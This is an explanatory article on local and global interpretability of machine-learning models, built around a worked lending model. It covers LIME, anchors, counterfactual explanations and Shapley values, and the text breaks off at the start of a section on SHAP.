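# Local and global interpretability: explaining one prediction or explaining the whole model

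## What is being explained: one prediction or the whole model

Local and global interpretability differ in how much of a machine-learning model's behavior they explain. Such a model is a function that a computer has fitted to data and that turns the description of a case into an output. A local explanation covers why the model gave a particular output for one input, or for inputs very close to it. When a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan, she wants a local explanation of why it refused her. A global explanation covers how the model behaves over the whole range of its intended inputs. The bank's risk department may want a global explanation to learn how the model treats applicants in general.

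The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses the same refused loan, and adds that the reply to the applicant does not lead to an understanding of the system. Its example of a global explanation is the SIR model from epidemiology, which describes an epidemic with a few differential equations. Once someone chooses the transition rates, the equations generate the whole course of the outbreak, and a reader can change a rate to see what follows. According to the textbook, such an explanation is often impossible for a deep neural network.

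A feature is one input variable of a model, such as the applicant's income. The score is the number that the model outputs, and the decision is the yes or no that comes from comparing the score with a threshold. A prediction is the model's output for one input, even if it doesn't concern the future. A black-box model is one whose workings are secret or too complex to read, so people study it through its inputs and outputs. Not seeing the workings is only a partial handicap because, as *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) points out, any yes-or-no classifier over discrete features amounts to a function from those features to a decision, however it works internally.

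In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a review of interpretability research on language models, Calderon and Reichart (2024) roughly sort people by whether they need local or global explanations. A person affected by a single decision wants a local explanation of it. A developer needs a local explanation to track down an odd failure and a global one to improve the model's parts. An auditor mostly wants to know about the whole model or about groups, for instance whether it performs equally well on two parts of the population. A scientist who uses a model to study the world wants the general pattern.

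### A model with eight possible inputs

Consider a lending model with three features, each of which takes the value −1 or +1. Length of employment is x1 (+1 for long, −1 for short). Kind of income is x2 (+1 for a steady salary, −1 for irregular earnings). Kind of loan is x3 (+1 for fixed monthly instalments, −1 for flexible repayments). The model, hereafter the worked model, computes

score = x1 + 2·x2·x3

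and the bank approves the loan if the score is positive. Each feature takes either value with equal chance, independently of the other two, so the eight possible applicants are equally common.

| Employment x1 | Income x2 | Loan x3 | Do income and loan match? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes | 3 | approve |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | no | −1 | refuse |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | no | −1 | refuse |
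| +1 | −1 | −1 | yes | 3 | approve |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | yes | 1 | approve |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | no | −3 | refuse |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | no | −3 | refuse |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | yes | 1 | approve |

The product x2·x3 is +1 when income and loan match (a salary with fixed instalments, or irregular earnings with flexible repayments) and −1 when they do not. It has weight 2 in the score and employment has weight 1, so employment can never outweigh it, and the decision depends only on whether x2 and x3 match. Changing an applicant's employment still changes the score by two points. A full explanation of the score therefore has to mention employment, while a full explanation of the decision can leave it out, so two correct explanations of the same refusal can disagree.

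The refused applicant in the second row has long employment, a steady salary and a request for flexible repayments. An explanation of her refusal can take several forms. An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. Her income and loan type form one, since the application would be refused for any value of x1. A surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to imitate the complex one, either near one input or everywhere.

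### The formal definitions

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) precisely define the difference between local and global surrogates in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They trained neural networks on people's tastes in recipes and searched for short logical rules that reproduce the networks' choices, but the definitions fit any model.

Write f for the function that the black box computes, 𝒯 for a class of candidate simple functions, and A for a region of possible inputs. A measure L(T, f, A) records how badly a candidate T matches f on that region. A second measure Ω(T) records how complex T is, for example the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. T is an *approximation* of f on A if

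L(T, f, A) ≤ inf L(T′, f, A) + ε,

where the infimum (the lowest value that the candidates can reach or come arbitrarily close to) runs over all T′ in 𝒯. In words, no candidate beats T by more than a tolerance ε. T is an *explanation* of f on A if it is also simple enough, that is, if Ω(T) ≤ κ for some chosen limit κ.

The choice of region does the rest:

- A global explanation is an explanation on X_rel, the part of the input space on which people intend to use the model.
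- A local explanation at an input x* is an explanation on the ball B_r(x*), which contains every input at distance r or less from x*.

So local and global explanations differ only in the region they cover, and they are the two ends of a scale. In the worked model, let the distance between two applicants be the number of features on which they differ. A ball of radius 1 around the refused applicant contains her and three neighbours. Radius 2 includes seven of the eight applicants, and radius 3 includes all of them, which makes the explanation global. The definition doesn't fix the radius r or the measure of distance, and changing either can change the explanation.

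The first condition has a weakness. It compares T only with the other candidates in 𝒯, so if every candidate is bad, a bad one qualifies. Suppose that 𝒯 contains only constant functions and that L is the average squared error. The best constant for the worked model over all eight applicants is 0, so "the score is always 0" meets the definition of a global explanation. Fossemò and colleagues clearly intend the error to be low as well, and in their experiments they separately measure how often the rules and the network agree. This is usually called fidelity, meaning how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates on a stated set of inputs. A fidelity figure means little if the inputs are not stated.

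Faithfulness is a broader notion that applies to explanations of any form. It is the degree to which an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an example in which researchers trained one system to choose actions in a game and a second to put the first system's strategy into words, using explanations that human players had written. The second system's explanations may read well and still fail to describe how the first system chose its actions.

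### Why additive models are the easy case

For some models it hardly matters which question one asks. A model is additive if its score has the form

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn),

a constant plus a separate function of each feature. Change the first feature from a to b and the score moves by g1(b) − g1(a). No other feature appears in that expression, so the change is the same for every applicant who makes it. One curve per feature describes the whole model, and anybody who wants to explain a single prediction can read the relevant points off the same curves. The local and the global account coincide.

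*Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, gives the example of the price of a flat, which may follow a curve as floor area increases. For a flat of 100 square metres, though, adding or removing ten square metres may change the price almost linearly. A straight-line explanation for that flat will have a different slope from one for a much larger flat, even though both describe parts of the same global curve. According to the chapter, local explanations can be more accurate than global ones because a complicated function is often simple over a small range.

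Two cautions apply even to additive models. First, it can be misleading to read one part of the model by itself. A linear model of house prices can give the number of rooms a negative weight, because floor area is also in the model and, at a fixed area, buyers may prefer fewer and larger rooms. The weight is correct, but only for comparing houses of the same area, and real houses with more rooms usually have more area too. Second, additivity in the score does not carry over to the decision, because whether a feature matters for the decision depends on how close the applicant's score is to the threshold. If the score is x1 + x2 + x3, each feature is either +1 or −1, and scores above zero are approved, then changing any feature moves any applicant's score by two points. But changing x1 would lose the loan for an applicant with values (+1, +1, −1) and not for one with (+1, +1, +1).

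Interactions break the agreement at the level of the score itself. An interaction, such as 2·x2·x3, is a joint effect of two or more features that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. Going from irregular earnings to a steady salary raises the score by four points for an applicant who wants fixed instalments and lowers it by four for one who wants flexible repayments. Averaged over all applicants, the effect of income is exactly zero, although income is one of the two features that determine every decision. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes the same effect in plots of how each individual's prediction changes with one feature. The lines look much alike unless features interact, in which case opposite effects can cancel in the average.

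The problem also occurs in real data. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. The feature that mattered most was roughly the area of the petals. *Setosa* flowers fell outside the *versicolor* class because their petals were smaller, and *virginica* flowers because theirs were larger. "Petal area matters" is a true global statement, but it doesn't explain why a particular flower was classified as it was. Similarly, the worked model refuses two applicants with long employment for different reasons. One has a salary that does not suit the loan, and the other has irregular earnings that do not suit it.

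A global explanation can also explain a single prediction if it is complete, like the formula of the worked model. Carrillo and colleagues hold that anyone who can interpret a model globally can do this, but they are wrong when the global explanation is a set of averages, which is often what people have for large models. A local explanation may not apply far beyond the input it explains. Saliency maps, for example, colour the pixels of an image by how strongly the output responds to them, and Lipton warns that a map may look very different if you move a single pixel. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds no evident link in general between how interpretable a model is locally and how interpretable it is globally.

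### Explanations for a region

A regional explanation holds for a stated group or region of inputs, such as some of the applicants rather than one or all of them. In the worked model, the score is x1 + 2·x2 for people who want fixed instalments and x1 − 2·x2 for people who want flexible repayments. Splitting on this feature replaces one model that contains an interaction with two additive formulas, which together give the exact score for all eight inputs. The right split is easy to see with three features but may not be with hundreds.

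Baehrens and colleagues found a regional pattern of this sort in a model for drug discovery. The model used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations, and the researchers tested it on 4,512 compounds. One substructure, the epoxide, is a known cause of mutations. In almost every non-steroid compound with an epoxide, adding more of it would have raised the predicted risk. In almost every steroid with one, adding more would have lowered the predicted risk very slightly. Chemists had established in 1983 that steroids are immune to epoxides, which is independent evidence that the pattern is real. A global list of dangerous substructures would put the epoxide near the top and mislead a chemist who works on steroids.

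*Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) notes that some authors treat explanations of a patient group as a separate category, but that they can also be classed as global or local. They are global if the analyst treats the group as a small population and describes the model's behaviour on it, and local if the analyst explains each member separately and then pools the results. When there are interactions within the group, the two methods can give different explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) finds that scientists more commonly use global interpretations, but that local ones are becoming important for discoveries about subgroups.

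### Two distinctions that cut across this one

People often run the local–global distinction together with two others, perhaps because surveys tend to present all three side by side.

The distinction between models that are readable by design and models that are explained afterwards (post hoc, in the literature) concerns where the explanation comes from, not its scope. Lipton's strictest test for a readable model is whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that test, he argues, linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, because a large enough one is too much for anyone to follow, and a compact neural network may be easier. Scope is a separate matter. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be unreadable globally but readable locally, because any one applicant follows only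 a short path of yes-or-no questions from the root to a leaf.

The other distinction is between model-specific methods, which use the inside of a particular type of model, and model-agnostic methods, which need only its inputs and outputs. Stiglic and colleagues combine this distinction with scope and find examples of all four combinations. Reading the whole of a small decision tree is a global, model-specific method, and extracting only the rules that apply to one patient is a local one. Surrogates are model-agnostic and may imitate the model everywhere or only around one case. Work on language models adds an important model-specific method, the search for circuits, which are sets of a network's internal parts, with the connections between them, that carry out a piece of behaviour.

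The categories overlap in some cases. *Methods Overview*, from the current edition of Molnar's textbook, gives an example. One way to explain a linear model's prediction is to multiply each feature of the case by its weight and subtract the average of that product over the data. This method looks model-specific because it uses the model's own weights, and the model is interpretable by design. But the resulting numbers are Shapley values, which textbooks usually list under post-hoc, model-agnostic methods.

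### How the distinction arose

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted to explain a neural network mostly tried to explain all of it, by extracting rules. Many of their techniques worked only for networks with a special architecture or training procedure. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik removed that requirement in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box. It generates inputs, uses the network to classify them, and grows a decision tree that reproduces the classifications, always expanding the tree where the expected gain in agreement is largest. Craven and Shavlik capped the tree at 15 internal nodes to keep it readable, which is effectively the limit κ in the later definition.

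They also measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agreed. It ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% over four datasets. On records of heart-disease patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. The extracted trees were thus useful models in their own right, but imperfect explanations of the network. Even on the dataset with the highest fidelity, the tree disagreed with the network on about one test case in 25, and a person with such a case would have received a reason for a decision the network did not make.

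Baehrens and colleagues set out to explain individual predictions. They observed that most explanation methods of the time gave one explanation for the whole training set, an "ensemble view" that could hide local peculiarities because they cancelled out. Among the common classifiers, only decision trees explained individual decisions. They proposed taking the gradient of the predicted probability at the input being explained, which is a list of numbers showing how fast the probability would change if each feature rose slightly. They cite several predecessors that also looked at single cases, including a 1992 measure of how much a conclusion in a probabilistic expert system depends on one piece of evidence, and two 2008 papers that explained individual predictions by leaving features out.

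By 2016 "interpretability" was a common term in machine learning, but Lipton complained that it had no agreed meaning. He listed local explanations as one of several kinds of post-hoc interpretation and asked researchers who called a model interpretable to say which notion they meant. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and tied the choice between global and local explanations to the task. Global explanations, which identify general patterns such as the features that govern how galaxies form, may suit scientific understanding or a search for bias, while someone who needs a justification for a rejected loan application is better served by a local explanation of that decision. They offered this pairing as a hypothesis to test,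 but later writers have often repeated it as a finding.

Practice moved towards local methods. In a survey of healthcare, Stiglic and colleagues describe a shift from global, model-specific methods to local, model-agnostic ones, and link it partly to the growth of medical datasets and the interest in treatment fitted to the individual patient. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) suggests that the popular local tools arose at least partly because it was so hard to produce a readable stand-in for an entire black-box model. It advises project teams to think "local-first", but concedes that the local tools have limitations too.

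## Explaining one prediction with a simple model fitted around it

The best-known local tool is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. It is a local surrogate that gives nearby inputs more weight than distant ones, rather than using a fixed cutoff. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025.

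### The five steps of LIME

1. **Perturb the input.** LIME describes the input as a list of components that a person can understand, such as the words of a text, the columns of a table, or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies, each of which keeps some components and replaces the rest. A replaced word disappears or gives way to a placeholder, a replaced patch turns grey, and a replaced table entry takes a reference value or a random one. A string of ones and zeros, the mask z′, records what each copy z has kept.
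2. **Query the model.** The black box gives a score f(z) to every copy. With 5,000 copies and a forest of 1,000 decision trees, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop. For a large image network they needed about ten minutes.
3. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy at distance D from the original x gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If it is small, only copies that are almost identical to the original have any influence.
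4. **Fit a sparse linear model.** LIME looks for a weighted sum g(z′) of at most K components that comes close to the black box's scores.
5. **Read the coefficients.** A positive coefficient means that keeping the component raises the score, and a negative one that it lowers the score.

Formally, the explanation is the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

L measures the error and Ω the complexity. Without Ω, the best explanation of a text classifier might involve thousands of words. In the published version, Ω is zero for up to K components and infinite for more, so an explanation can use at most K. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights.

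Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two limits of their method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the tone is not in any one patch. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested reporting the local error along with the explanation.

### How the width changes the answer

In the worked model, score = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the applicant (1, 1, 1) has long employment, a steady salary and fixed instalments, so her score is 3. LIME can keep each feature or redraw it at random, which makes eight masks. A redrawn feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its contribution averages to zero. Redrawing only employment lowers the average score from 3 to 2. Redrawing only income or only the loan type lowers it to 1. Redrawing both also gives 1, because the product x2·x3 already averages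 to zero once either of them is random.

In a very narrow neighbourhood, only the single redraws matter, and the coefficients are the 1, 2 and 2 points by which they lower the output. If all eight masks have equal weight, the coefficient for income is the average of two effects: redrawing income lowers the output by 2 points when the loan type is kept and by 0 when the loan type is already random. That average is 1, and the coefficients become (1, 1, 1).

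Widths between these extremes give intermediate answers. The values in the table hold when every mask comes up equally often before weighting and D² is the number of redrawn features.

| Width σ | Employment | Income | Loan type | Surrogate's score for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.62 |
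| unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but income matters twice as much as employment at one end of the table and equally at the other. Employment does not interact with the other features, and its coefficient stays the same.

The way LIME encodes the copies also affects the explanation. *bLIMEy* (2019) describes how, for tables, LIME draws fresh values and then records whether each feature's new value matches the original. With this encoding, a narrow neighbourhood gives (2, 4, 4), the same proportions as before. An unlimited neighbourhood gives (2, 0, 0), so the explanation omits the two features that determine every decision. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proved more generally that changing a parameter of LIME can make important features disappear from the explanation.

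*Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still argue about how to set the width, and that a reasonable choice is difficult or impossible when nobody knows what the model's surface looks like. People usually want an explanation because they don't know what the surface looks like.

The linear model also gets the applicant's own score wrong, except in the limit of a very narrow neighbourhood, as the last column of the table shows. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) measured the gap between LIME's linear model and neural networks with outputs between −1 and +1, using 16 datasets. LIME's output differed from the network's in all 160 cases, and the average gap for a dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was greater than 1, which is enough to put the linear model's output on the wrong side of zero.

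### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know if LIME could reveal that a model was right for the wrong reasons. One of their examples was a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

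They then deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

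| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and a second look alone might have helped some students. The flaw also suited LIME, because snow occupies definite patches of the image. The experiment is good evidence that local explanations can expose a crude shortcut to people who know what a shortcut is, but it gives little idea of how often they would expose a subtle one.

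### Rules instead of sums

A list of coefficients doesn't tell the reader how far it applies. If "not" counts towards a positive review in one sentence, a reader may wrongly assume that it does in the next. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, responded with explanations in the form of rules, building on an idea from *Nothing Else Matters* (2016). An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that almost always lead to the same output. Two numbers describe it:

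- **Precision** is the share of inputs meeting the conditions for which the model gives the same output as for the original.
- **Coverage** is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions.

For the approved applicant (1, 1, 1) in the worked model, some of the candidate rules are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 50% | 25% |
| x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 | 100% | 25% |
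| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 | 100% | 12.5% |

The best anchor is "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1". Since its precision is 100% over all possible inputs, it is also a sufficient reason. The anchor leaves out employment because it explains the decision, whereas LIME explained the score. The rule "income and loan match" would also have 100% precision and would cover half of the applicants, but it can't be an anchor because anchors can only join conditions on single features with "and".

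In realistic models, a perfect rule may be too long to be useful. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan approval that six conditions would guarantee. Using only two of them, on income and debt, would leave a 2% chance of a different decision. Anchors trades certainty for a shorter rule by accepting any rule whose precision is above a chosen threshold. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the output as the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach the threshold with high probability.

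In practice, the algorithm estimates a rule's precision from samples because it can't compute the precision exactly. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard code for text minimises the rule's length instead of maximising its coverage, because coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more. The rule can still be long, and Koriche and colleagues observe that a rule can always reach the precision threshold by including every feature, but it then describes only the original input.

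*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) tested anchors with the default precision threshold of 95%, and every rule exceeded it. Coverage was relatively high for single decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex kind of tree model. Anchors therefore seem to meet their precision threshold, but their rules may apply to few other cases when the model is complicated.

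### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. The changed input x′ minimises the distance d(x, x′) among all inputs whose decision differs from that of x. The approved applicant has two such explanations, since changing either her income or her loan type lowers her score from 3 to −1. Changing her employment lowers it only to 1, so the loan is still approved.

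Counterfactuals are more interesting to people who have been refused, and Carrillo and colleagues recommend them for showing such people what they could do about the refusal. Lawyers have also taken an interest in them. The refused applicant from the earlier example, who has a steady salary, would get the loan if she accepted fixed instalments, or if she gave up her salary for irregular earnings. Each option changes one feature, so the two are equally small when measured by the number of features changed, but only the first is sensible advice. The definition lets the analyst decide which features can change and how to compare changes in different features, such as a year of employment and a thousand euros of income.

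Anchors and counterfactuals complement each other. The anchor for this applicant, "steady salary and flexible repayments", is her sufficient reason, and each counterfactual breaks one of its conditions. Neither gives a number for how much a feature matters, so both avoid the arguments about coefficients, but both still depend on which inputs the method considers.

### Different explanations for the same prediction

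The most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME*, is instability, meaning that repeated runs of the algorithm give different results. *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes this mostly to the random choice of copies. Suppose a run on the worked model includes 20 copies of the applicant (1, 1, 1) in which only the loan type is redrawn. Each copy scores either 3 or −1. Their average should be 1, but with 20 draws it has a standard error of 0.45, so the coefficient for loan type, which should be 2 in a narrow neighbourhood, could easily come out at 1.5 or 2.5. With 2,000 such copies the standard error falls to about 0.04. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes Lee and colleagues' finding that LIME coloured image patches differently from run to run.

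More samples cannot cure the second kind of instability, where two nearly identical inputs get different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured it by searching the neighbourhood of each input for the point that maximised

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the explanation of x. A large value means that a small step in the input can produce a big change in the explanation. They compared seven methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. When they added slight noise to an image, the network's confidence barely moved, but the explanations varied considerably. All the methods suffered, LIME most of all. For a simple linear classifier, by contrast, LIME's explanations were stable.

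These figures probably mix the two kinds of instability. LIME draws new copies for every explanation, and dividing the random differences by a very small distance makes them look very large. But because LIME was slow, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave it only 40 evaluations per search, compared with 200 for most other methods, so they may have missed its worst cases.

An explanation also may not need to be stable when the model isn't. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish two purposes for explanations. An engineer debugging a network wants to see everything that influenced the output, including the network's reaction to noise, while someone who wants to learn about the subject the network models needs the influences that persist throughout the neighbourhood.

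Stability is also different from correctness, since a method that always returned the same list of features would be perfectly stable but useless. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME with two other methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for the right attributions to be known. LIME was the least robust of the three but the most accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly found that LIME recovered over 90% of the features that simple text classifiers used.

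### Inputs that never occur

LIME fits its simple model to made-up variations of the input, using the original model's scores for them. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) object in *Regional Explanations* that the usual way of sampling ignores how features depend on one another. Redrawing features separately can produce a pregnant man, or a flat with eight rooms and 20 square metres. Nothing like these examples appeared in the model's training data, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but LIME includes them in the fit like any others.

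In the worked model all eight applicants exist. Suppose instead that nobody with irregular earnings ever asks for fixed instalments. In a narrow neighbourhood of (1, 1, 1), the coefficient of 2 for income then comes entirely from the score of −1 that the model gives to the imaginary applicant (1, −1, 1). If the bank changed that score to 3, the coefficient would fall to 0, although the bank would treat every real applicant as before. A developer can therefore manipulate explanations that depend on such inputs by changing the model's behaviour for inputs that no real applicant will have.

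The settings Koriche and colleagues used give some idea of how common impossible inputs can be. They split each numerical feature into four brackets, each with a yes-or-no indicator, so a real case has exactly one "yes" per feature. Their sampling then flipped every indicator independently, with a probability of about 0.27 in the main experiment. The share of copies in which a feature still falls into exactly one bracket works out to about 40%. Their Californian housing data has eight such features, so only about one copy in 1,500 describes a house that could exist. In the rest, at least one feature lies in several brackets at once or in none. LIME and the rival methods all worked from these samples, so the measured errors are weak evidence about real houses.

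Anchors and counterfactuals have the same weakness. An anchor's precision depends on the altered copies of the input used to estimate it, and a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets a different decision, may be an input that cannot exist.

### Repairs

The simplest way to reduce random variation is to draw more copies, but this takes longer. *OptiLIME* describes a variant that instead uses only points from the training data, selected by clustering. This variant gives the same answer every time and avoids impossible inputs, but it may approximate the model badly where there are few training points. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants designed to improve the sampling.

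Widening the neighbourhood also makes the explanation more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved this for C-LIME, a version of LIME that perturbs the input with random noise of standard deviation σ. When the input changes, the explanation changes by at most G/(2σ) times as much, where G is the model's steepest gradient, so doubling σ halves the bound. But a wider neighbourhood also makes the explanation less local, so it gives less detail about the case at hand.

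Koriche and colleagues fix the mismatch at the input itself by requiring the linear model to reproduce the black box's output there exactly, while using no more than a fixed number of features. This sometimes makes the fit to the surrounding copies slightly worse. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the error was 0.104, compared with 0.094 for LIME. However, inputs that are indistinguishable from the original under the explanation tend to get more similar outputs from the black box. The method is designed to increase this similarity, so the comparison favours it. The exact match still matters, because an explanation that misstates the prediction it explains is hard to defend.

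Amoukou and Brunel explain a region of inputs rather than a single one. They measure how much a model's error on each observation increases without a given feature, group observations with similar increases, and use each group's average as the explanation for its members. This should be more stable than LIME. However, the method compares models retrained with and without the feature, so it measures how useful the feature is for predicting the outcome, which may differ from how a particular bank's model uses it.

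### What LIME computes

People used LIME for several years without knowing what its coefficients converge to, and this is now partly understood. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived an explicit formula for the coefficients on tabular data as the number of samples goes to infinity. If the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features that the model doesn't use get a coefficient of zero. For models that divide the input space into boxes, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that can mislead.

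*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found a similar formula for text and showed that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. In the worked model, the term x1 likewise always contributes a coefficient of 1 for employment, and only the share of 2·x2·x3 that goes to income and loan type varies with the width. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that if the model is smooth, the coefficient of a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. This attribution method adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as the image changes from a reference image to the real one.

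So with enough samples LIME computes a definite result, but that result depends on the width, the encoding and the replacement values as well as on the model. *Explaining the Explainer* also proved that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero, however many samples one draws. Amoukou and Brunel give an example in which this matters. The feature x6 acts as a switch that determines whether the score depends on x1 and x2 or on x3 and x4. LIME has trouble identifying which two features are in use for a given input, because some copies of the input have the switch in the other position. They count any credit for x3 and x4 as an error when the switch selects x1 and x2. That is right if the question concerns this input with the switch as it is, but a surrogate fitted to a neighbourhood that includes both switch positions describes the model's behaviour across both.

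## Dividing one prediction among its input features

LIME's coefficients depend on a width the user has to choose, and they usually don't add up to the score they explain. The Shapley value has neither problem. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players has earned together. When it is used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The features' attributions always add up to that difference.

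### Adding the features one at a time

Suppose a bank clerk knows the worked model, score = x1 + 2·x2·x3, but knows nothing about the applicant. Her best guess at the score is the average over all eight applicants, which is 0. She then learns the applicant's features one at a time and updates her guess after each. Each feature's credit is the change in her guess when she learns it.

The approved applicant (1, 1, 1) has a score of 3. Learning the applicant's employment raises the guess by 1, whenever we learn it. Learning the income before the loan type leaves the guess unchanged, because x2·x3 averages to zero while the loan type is unknown. Whichever of income and loan type we learn later gets the full 2 points. Since the order is arbitrary, the Shapley value averages over all orders.

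| Order | Employment | Income | Loan type |
|---|---|---|---|
| employment, income, loan type | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| employment, loan type, income | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| income, employment, loan type | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| income, loan type, employment | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| loan type, employment, income | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| loan type, income, employment | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The general formula groups the orders by what the clerk already knows. Let n be the number of features and v(S) her best guess when she knows the features in the set S. The credit for feature i is

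φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change that feature i brings, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before it.

For the refused applicant (1, 1, −1), the same calculation gives credits of (1, −1, −1), which add up to her score of −1. Employment gets a credit of 1 in both cases, although it never changes a decision. This is correct, because the credits divide up the score, not the decision. To explain the decision, one can count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The average is then ½, and the approved applicant's credits are (0, ¼, ¼). But the standard approach uses the score even for classifiers, according to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. A refused applicant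 may therefore read that her long employment counted in her favour, even though changing it could not have affected the decision.

### Why this average and no other

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) lists as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole difference between the final guess and the first one.
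- Symmetry: two features that bring the same change to every set get the same credit.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the guess gets nothing.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two simpler functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under the two.

In the worked model, the axioms allow only one division. Additivity lets us treat x1 and 2·x2·x3 separately. In x1, income and loan type are dummies, so employment gets the whole point. In 2·x2·x3, employment is the dummy, and symmetry splits the 2 points equally between income and loan type.

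The axioms apply to v, but a model alone doesn't define v. Someone has to decide what the clerk should guess when she knows only some of the features, and the axioms don't help with that decision.

### SHAP and its weighted regression

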